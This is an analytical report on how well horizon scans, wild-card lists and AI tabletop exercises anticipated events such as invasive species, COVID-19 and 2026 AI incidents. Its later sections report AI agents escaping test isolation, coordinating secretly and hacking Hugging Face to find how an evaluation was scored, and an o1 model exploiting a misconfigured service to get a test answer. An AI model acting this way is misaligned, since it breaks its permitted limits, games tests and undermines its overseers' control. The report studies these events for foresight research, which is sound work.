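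A rough comparison based on the published figures suggests that the experts did better than chance. Their 92 names included 31 arrivals. Even if all 112 unlisted arrivals had been among the 591 candidates, only 143 of the candidates (24%) would have arrived, so 92 names drawn from them at random would have included at most about 22 arrivals on average.

Some of that advantage may come from closer monitoring. In *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*, Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026) point out that officials and volunteers watch for listed species, so they detect more of them. Haubrock and colleagues also object to counting an arrival as a success when the list was meant to prevent damage. The 31 arrivals include the raccoon, the striped skunk and the coati, none of which had established a wild population.

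Much of what the experts got right could have been predicted from existing records. Among the listed species, those that had reached Britain before had about a 52% chance of arriving again, against 23% for the rest. Choosing species by that fact alone would have worked about as well as the experts' top 30, of which 53% arrived. Species already living in more of the nearby countries were also more likely to arrive. Listing therefore worked best for events with a precedent, rather than for discontinuities. *Trouble on the horizon* argues that predicting particular species is not horizon scanning, because a scan should look for changes in the politics, trade and technology that drive invasions.

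Haubrock and colleagues want to know whether scanning reduces harm. Peyton and colleagues suggest that officials found listed species sooner and dealt with them better, as with the yellow-legged hornet, but did not measure this. Researchers could compare how quickly officials responded to the 31 listed arrivals and the 24 unlisted ones that may be harmful. They would have to account for how dangerous each species is, because officials may respond faster to the most dangerous ones, listed or not.

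### An old essay marked by chatbots

Forecasts about society are harder to mark than a forecast that a hornet will arrive. In 1999 Ian Miles of the University of Manchester published an essay on the future of belief in UFOs, psychic powers and other things that mainstream science rejects. He expected people to become more tolerant of such claims and less trusting of experts. *Back to the Fortean Future* describes how Miles later gave the essay to five chatbots. He asked each to list the essay's forecasts and score them from 1 (completely incorrect) to 10 (completely correct).

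The chatbots returned 58 items with an average score of 8.45. Miles found that his general patterns had held up well, and better than his specific forecasts. The splintering of authority and expertise got one of the highest scores. A forecast that fewer people would believe UFOs were alien spacecraft got one of the lowest, because US congressional hearings had brought the idea back into mainstream politics.

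Sutherland and Ockendon seem to have found the reverse. They say their most successful issues are often specific ones, such as lionfish colonising the Atlantic. General forecasts are easier to get right, but Sutherland and Ockendon want issues that people can respond to, and nobody can do much about a general decline in trust.

The average of 8.45 is weak evidence that Miles was right. The chatbots chose which forecasts to score, so they could pass over the failures, and they could not lower his score for anything he had failed to foresee. One chatbot supplied 25 of the 58 items, so it had a large influence on the average. Claude scored a claim about transplant patients acquiring their donors' characteristics, which Miles says was not his forecast. Claude also rated as completely accurate a forecast that critics would keep accusing such essays of opening the "floodgates of unreason", and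 cited disputes over vaccines and climate change. Grok gave a low score to a forecast that predicted both this criticism and more such essays, because it had found few of the essays.

Miles reports that a later comparison, in which seven chatbots marked the same 25 forecasts, largely supports his provisional conclusions. Using a fixed list stops the chatbots from choosing what to mark, but they may still fit recent events to almost any claim. He could test for this by having them mark the opposite forecasts too. If "people will trust experts more" also scored 7 or 8, the original scores would be very weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

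### Pandemics

COVID-19 is the best test of whether lists contain the surprises that matter, because it affected almost every organisation that had made one. Petersen's wild cards of 1997 included a deadly worldwide epidemic. IFTF, the Institute for the Future, which helped to introduce the term "wild card", had several related forecasts:

- A map of the coming decade from 2010 included "Anticipatory Quarantines", in which people take precautions early because infections spread so fast in a connected world.
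- Scenarios about food from 2011 included a pandemic of a disease that passes from animals to people.
- A scenario of collapse from 2012 followed a cattle rancher through the aftermath of such a pandemic.

Listing a pandemic took little foresight. There were four influenza pandemics in about a century, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. At that rate the chance of at least one in any ten years is about a third, so someone with no special knowledge would have listed one. In IFTF's essay, a writer who worked on the 2012 scenario as an intern admits that the forecasts were not a great stretch of the imagination.

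Even so, some lists omitted pandemics. The 14 wild cards for European transport did not include one, which was a failure of imagination, and six years later COVID-19 grounded much of the world's air fleet.

In a 2020 scan, before the pandemic, South African conservationists listed the risk of diseases passing from animals to people. They acknowledge in *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* that they had not considered how a pandemic would affect conservation. The effects included the loss of tourist income, which many nature reserves depend on.

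In October 2016 the British government simulated a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which involved ministers and hundreds of officials and showed that the country was not ready. Many of the weaknesses it exposed remained in 2020, so the country's lack of readiness was largely a failure to act. It was also partly a failure of imagination, because planners had prepared for influenza. They assumed that the disease would spread whatever anyone did, so they gave little thought to mass testing or lockdowns.

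These failures need different remedies. A longer list would have helped the transport researchers. The South African conservationists needed to work out how an event they had already listed would affect their own budgets. British officials needed somebody with the money and authority to correct the weaknesses they had found.

IFTF's essay concludes that the forecasts failed because they did not sound ridiculous enough. Its author thinks a vivid first-person account of life in a pandemic, with weddings held over Zoom and birthdays spent in quarantine, could have persuaded readers to act. But the author chose those details after living through them. Cygnus also counts against the idea, because people who had spent days acting out a pandemic still did not fix most of the problems they found.

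One vague entry did lead to action. In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X" to its list of research priorities, to represent a serious epidemic caused by something not yet known to infect people. The entry deserves no credit as a forecast, because almost any new disease would fit it, but it was a sensible reason to fund vaccine methods that scientists can adapt quickly. In 2020 researchers at Oxford used a method against COVID-19 that they had already tested in a vaccine against MERS, another disease caused by a coronavirus. An assessor should therefore mark an entry's accuracy and usefulness separately.

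### Artificial intelligence on old lists

Several early lists included artificial intelligence, but in forms that are hard to compare with what happened. Petersen's list, for example, had an entry about machines that acquire more and more attributes of sentient beings. By late 2026 chatbots could talk about having feelings, and some users believed them, but researchers disagreed about whether chatbots had any. One assessor could therefore mark the entry as right and another as wrong. The entry also focused on what machines might become, while schools and employers have mostly had to deal with their practical abilities, such as writing essays or computer programs.

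Miles's 1999 essay named "malign intelligent agents" among the new paranormal phenomena that people would connect with technology. The chatbot Gemini gave this forecast full marks, citing widespread concern about AI and online stories of haunted software. The stories fit the forecast, but the concern doesn't, because fear of a real program is not belief in the paranormal. The break-ins that AI agents carried out in 2026 don't fit it either, since they weren't supernatural.

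In 2016 the annual conservation scan listed artificial superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues report in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* that this issue has since developed rapidly. AI in general has, and Mongabay notes that conservationists now use it routinely for monitoring and analysis. But software that identifies bird calls in recordings is not superintelligence, and in October 2026 people still disagreed about whether any system matched the full range of human abilities. The scan had the right subject, but the AI that had arrived by then was less extreme than superintelligence and already in wide use.

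Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was a bestseller in 2014, so a well-read person with no interest in conservation could have put AI on a list. The panel still deserves credit for asking what AI might mean for wildlife when few of its colleagues did.

The scan's rules now make it less likely to list AI in general. Participants score issues for novelty as well as impact. For 2026, the organisers treated an issue as too well known if more than 55% of the panel had heard of it, though participants could argue for keeping it. The AI entries that made the list are narrow, such as cheap devices that identify animals without an internet connection and chips that compute with light. This rule suits a search for neglected issues, but a reader who mistook the result for a list of the most important changes would conclude that small devices were the most important AI development in 2026. An organisation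 needs a separate list of large, well-known changes that nobody has prepared for.

In 2010, "any pupil can get a passable essay in seconds, free of charge" would have been a more useful list entry than "AI", which would not have prepared schools for ChatGPT. The longer entry would have sounded odd at the time, but it specifies who is affected and how, so a school could have used it to work out in advance how to set homework.

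## What strange elements have added to exercises about advanced AI

People have run many exercises about advanced AI, usually to train officials or start a public debate rather than to test foresight methods. In the best-documented ones, the organisers choose the strange element and the participants work out its consequences, whereas under Dator's approach futurists have to come up with the ridiculous idea themselves.

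### A contest with a compulsory happy ending

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, ran a *Worldbuilding competition* that offered up to $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of the world in 2045. Entrants had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person, had existed for at least five years by then. They also had to assume that the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, and that there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes. The worlds they described had to be plausible and hopeful.

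The contest attracted 144 teams with 352 members. Each team wrote two accounts of a day in somebody's life, answered set questions and made an original work such as a picture or a video. Teams also had to provide a timeline, ideally with at least two events and one statistic for each year from 2022 to 2045. The timeline pushed teams to explain how their world came about, a step that UNESCO's Futures Literacy Laboratories deliberately left out.

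At least one entrant found the happy ending less believable than the arrival of AGI. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, this entrant called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop as fast as it did in their story and for people to handle it well enough to survive. Although the organisers had asked for plausibility, the rules required this entrant to write a scenario they found strange. Someone who expected a fast transition to end in disaster had to describe how people could avoid it. The rules also excluded stories with a catastrophe along the way or without AGI by 2045.

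Entrants included professional researchers, and a joint team from two research centres won second prize, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Wagner, a contestant, noted in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest* that the institute also wanted readers' feedback on the 20 finalists. Prizes and comments show which worlds people preferred, but not whether the ground rules led to better ideas.

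The timelines could be tested more strictly by counting how many of their events have happened. If every finalist filled in every year, at least 120 events are dated 2023 to 2025 and can now be checked. A high count would be informative, though a low one would not mean the teams had failed, because they were trying to be hopeful rather than accurate.

### Games with an AI race built in

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form scenario exercise and became a more structured tabletop game in 2019. Players represent states, such as the United States and China, or AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and all of them are trying to build radically transformative AI. After dozens of games over almost four years, the three lead facilitators found that races between the players were destabilising, that international agreements often came under strain, and that cybersecurity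 and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These observations come from the people who ran the game. The game's rules also partly caused the race. If every player is trying to build the same technology, they are likely to race whatever they think of racing. The more useful lessons are about what players did during the race, such as which agreements they tried and how those agreements broke down.

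The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the future of AI, runs its own tabletop exercise for groups on request. In April 2025 it also published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the following few years. In the exercise, the person playing the AI draws the AI's goals from a set that includes some people would approve of, some they would not, and mixtures of the two. This resembles a card game, but the designers have limited the draw to possibilities they consider relevant.

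Changing one premise can show how much the outcome depends on it. In one version of a game, an unusually cautious American government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the cautious power and the AIs won easily, possibly because China had much less leverage over the other players. Single games can't establish that explanation, because a different group might have negotiated better, but they give planners a specific claim to examine.

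### A cyberattack with no human attacker

RAND's Robot Insurgency is a two-hour exercise about a cyberattack on the United States. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, in which a total of 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Seventeen of the participants were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts.

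In the first turn, an attack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, for unknown reasons. The organisers told participants to assume that technology and world politics had otherwise barely changed, so the agents are the only major departure from the present.

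Participants get this news halfway through, so the exercise shows roughly what the strange element added. Smith and colleagues list seven issues that shaped participants' decisions. Five would also arise after a large attack by human hackers: who did it, whether more attacks were coming, which machines the government could shut down, which infrastructure to disconnect, and what side effects emergency measures would have. A sixth, the public's reaction, came up in both turns. Only the seventh, what a rogue AI's goals might be and how to communicate with it, depended on the second turn.

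The count understates the effect, however, because participants already suspected a rogue AI in the first turn. They wanted to mobilise against China if it had launched the attack, but wanted its immediate help in locking down networks if AI agents were responsible. The United States could hardly do both, so the possibility of an AI attacker made misidentifying the culprit much more dangerous. Participants therefore looked for steps that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

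RAND's analysts drew these findings from their own notes, and the team changed the scenario slightly between runs. A version that blamed a criminal gang in the second turn would show more clearly what the AI contributed. The scenario summary also does not explain how the agents escaped control. Without that explanation, officials can practise responding to the crisis but can't learn how to prevent it.

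RAND has since used the format widely. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, explain that each scenario in the series has to be both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a world transformed by AI. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations. Girven, one of the researchers, calls these crises "plausible", although many people would call some of them absurd.

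### Canada's ranked disruptions

Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, presents 35 disruptions in *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024). It identified them through reading, interviews, workshops and its own analysis of change. About 500 people inside and outside government rated the likelihood and impact of each disruption from 1 to 5 and estimated when it could happen.

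"Artificial intelligence runs wild" came sixth, with an expected date six years away. Despite the title, the entry describes AI developing rapidly and spreading everywhere while society fails to keep up. An official could reasonably have claimed in 2024 that this was already happening. The commentary is more specific and mentions AI exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A separate entry about cyberattacks disabling such infrastructure came fourth, but its description doesn't identify the attackers.

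Respondents put the AI entry among the ten most likely disruptions but not among the ten with the greatest impact. Policy Horizons Canada then picked eight disruptions it thought respondents had underrated, including a civil war in the United States. None was specifically about AI. The average dates also don't show how much respondents disagreed. If half expect something in two years and half in ten, the average is six years, although nobody gave that answer.

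In spring 2025, staff from the same unit helped run a full-day exercise on AI and national security. The Canadian think tank CIGI organised it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. According to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the participants came from government, academia and business. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its AI scenarios in several steps, with structured feedback from independent experts. It also sought informal feedback from other projects, including *AI 2027*. Feedback from other projects can improve a scenario, but it also means that the projects' warnings are not independent.

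### Three events from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and acknowledged that the models had reduced safeguards.

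InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) puts the number of agents at roughly 700. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of the AI-testing organisation METR and a Redwood Research contractor, describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their account is therefore better evidence of how the attack unfolded than of what made it possible.

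The agents were still working on the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been searching Hugging Face's data for answers that would help them pass it. METR later concluded that most of the activity seemed aimed at finding out how the evaluation was scored. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training that summer. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around another restriction on internet access. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. All of these pauses were temporary or partial, and neither company gave up building more capable models.

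Third, AI systems began to lead some AI research. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The exact share is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

### What the earlier exercises contained

The table lists the closest match to each event among these exercises and scenarios.

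| Event in 2026 | Closest earlier example | What it included | What it lacked | Where the strange element came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents under test attack Hugging Face | Robot Insurgency, by Smith and colleagues, 2025 | A cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls | The test, and the cooperation between isolated agents | A shock chosen by the organisers |
| The same attack | The list by Policy Horizons Canada, 2024 | AI exploits weaknesses in infrastructure | Agents, a test and a developer that loses control | Scanning, then a survey |
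| Developers pause training | *AI 2027*, published in 2025 | A company slows down after it finds that it can't trust its own model | An attack on another company | Derivation, helped by tabletop games |
| AI leads part of AI research | *AI 2027*, published in 2025 | AI agents speed up AI research by early 2026 | A figure comparable with Anthropic's | Derivation |

Robot Insurgency got the type of attack right but most of the circumstances wrong. The real agents killed nobody, took over no factories and were working on a task that people gave them. Still, participants in the exercise asked for a way to tell whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or deliberate. Hugging Face needed to know this in July, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended.

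In September 2024 OpenAI reported an odd result from a hacking test of its model o1. The program that the model was supposed to attack had failed to start, so the model found a badly configured service on the computer running the test and used it to get the answer. Someone scanning for weak signals could have asked what a more capable model would do if the answer were on somebody else's computer.

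Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several later warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Imagining such a breakout in a workshop would have added little unless the workshop also made people respond to the evidence they had. Ansoff's filters describe this failure to respond better than continuity bias does.

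The idea of pausing AI development was less strange than it sounds. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Later that year Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. *AI 2027* deserves limited credit for anticipating a slowdown, because it has one ending in which the company slows down and another in which it keeps racing, so one of them would have resembled events whatever developers did.

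AI-led research is the clearest success for derivation. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design still better machines. He wrongly thought such a machine would probably exist before 2000. *AI 2027* gave a much more precise scenario, in which AI assistants let the leading company improve its algorithms 50% faster by early 2026. That figure can't be checked directly against Anthropic's estimate, because a model can lead a quarter of the work without making the work as a whole 50% faster.

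None of the matches came from a rule requiring participants to include something absurd. This is weak evidence against such rules, because none of these exercises used one to look for new threats. The worldbuilding contest came closest, but its entrants had to imagine things going well.

### How easily an old scenario seems to fit

Anyone who searches enough old exercises for a resemblance to a real event will probably find one. If each of 50 independent scenarios has a 5% chance of resembling the event by luck, the chance of at least one match is about 92%. Coincidences also seem more meaningful in hindsight. In Robot Insurgency, a week passes before anyone identifies the attackers, and OpenAI took a week to do so after the real attack ended, but a week is also a convenient gap between two turns of a game.

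The exercises look less prescient when we start with their scenarios and check what actually happened. RAND set Robot Insurgency in late 2025 and early 2026, and no AI agents took over the world's factories in those months. RAND was not making a forecast, so this is not a criticism of the exercise. But anyone who credits it for resembling the Hugging Face attack should also count the parts that did not happen.

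Choosing three events because they happened and sound strange introduces another bias, since it leaves out events that planners thought strange but that never happened. No survey shows how many people in 2020 would have called these three absurd.

Researchers could check the table above with a blind comparison. They would write short descriptions of ten real events and ten invented ones, in the same style, and give them to judges who do not follow AI news. For each event, the judges would find the closest earlier scenario and rate how specifically it matches. If the invented events got equally good matches, the table would mean very little.

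### Workers and minds that can be copied

The economy of copied workers that Hanson described is one of the largest possible discontinuities that have not happened yet, but his method of reasoning forward from a premise also works on narrower questions. Many banks require two employees to approve a large payment. Suppose each employee misses a forged invoice 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both will miss it 0.25% of the time. If the bank replaces them with two copies of one AI model that have the same error rate and always make the same mistakes, it will still be following its two-approval rule, but both copies will miss the forged invoice 5% of the time, which is 20 times as often.

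Copies don't always behave alike, because they may have different instructions or information. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to METR. A bank could therefore measure how often its two copies fail on the same forged invoices before deciding whether it needs a different model, or a person, for the second approval.

A ridiculous prompt might also lead to the same problem. When a facilitator asks what would happen if one employee turned up for work 10,000 times on the same morning, someone may notice how many rules depend on counting people. Public consultations count responses, and shops rely on the number of good reviews. The prompt is useful for finding such rules, but not for predicting when anyone will exploit them.

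A list of wild cards needs an entry more specific than "digital workers", such as an AI agent that copies itself onto rented computers and pays the rent by selling its work. From that detail, a planner can see that the companies renting out the computers would notice it first. Scanners could ask those companies to report accounts that no person or firm admits to owning. A tabletop game could then test whether officials would shut down a data centre that also runs a hospital's records. The game would show how officials might decide, but it would not show whether they will ever face that decision.

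An organisation can also limit the damage without settling any of these questions. It could cap the number of agents each account can start and require a person to approve any increase. The cap would help against a thief, a programming error or a rogue agent, although it would also slow legitimate work.

Copyable minds raise harder problems than copyable workers do, because there is no agreed test for whether an AI system has experiences. People debating whether such systems should vote can easily take for granted that they have minds, which is what Nordmann objected to in plausibility squared. Some conclusions don't depend on that assumption. If every copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could win an election, so a country would have to change how it counts votes before giving any to software.

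The available signals are ambiguous. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic promised to store its publicly released models after retiring them, partly in case the models have interests that matter morally. This may be the start of a change in how the law treats software, or only an easy precaution by one company.

Horizon scanners looking for early signs that human minds could be copied can at least follow progress in mapping brains. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is not a working copy. A better early sign would be a simulated fly that behaves like a real one in situations its designers had not used to build it.
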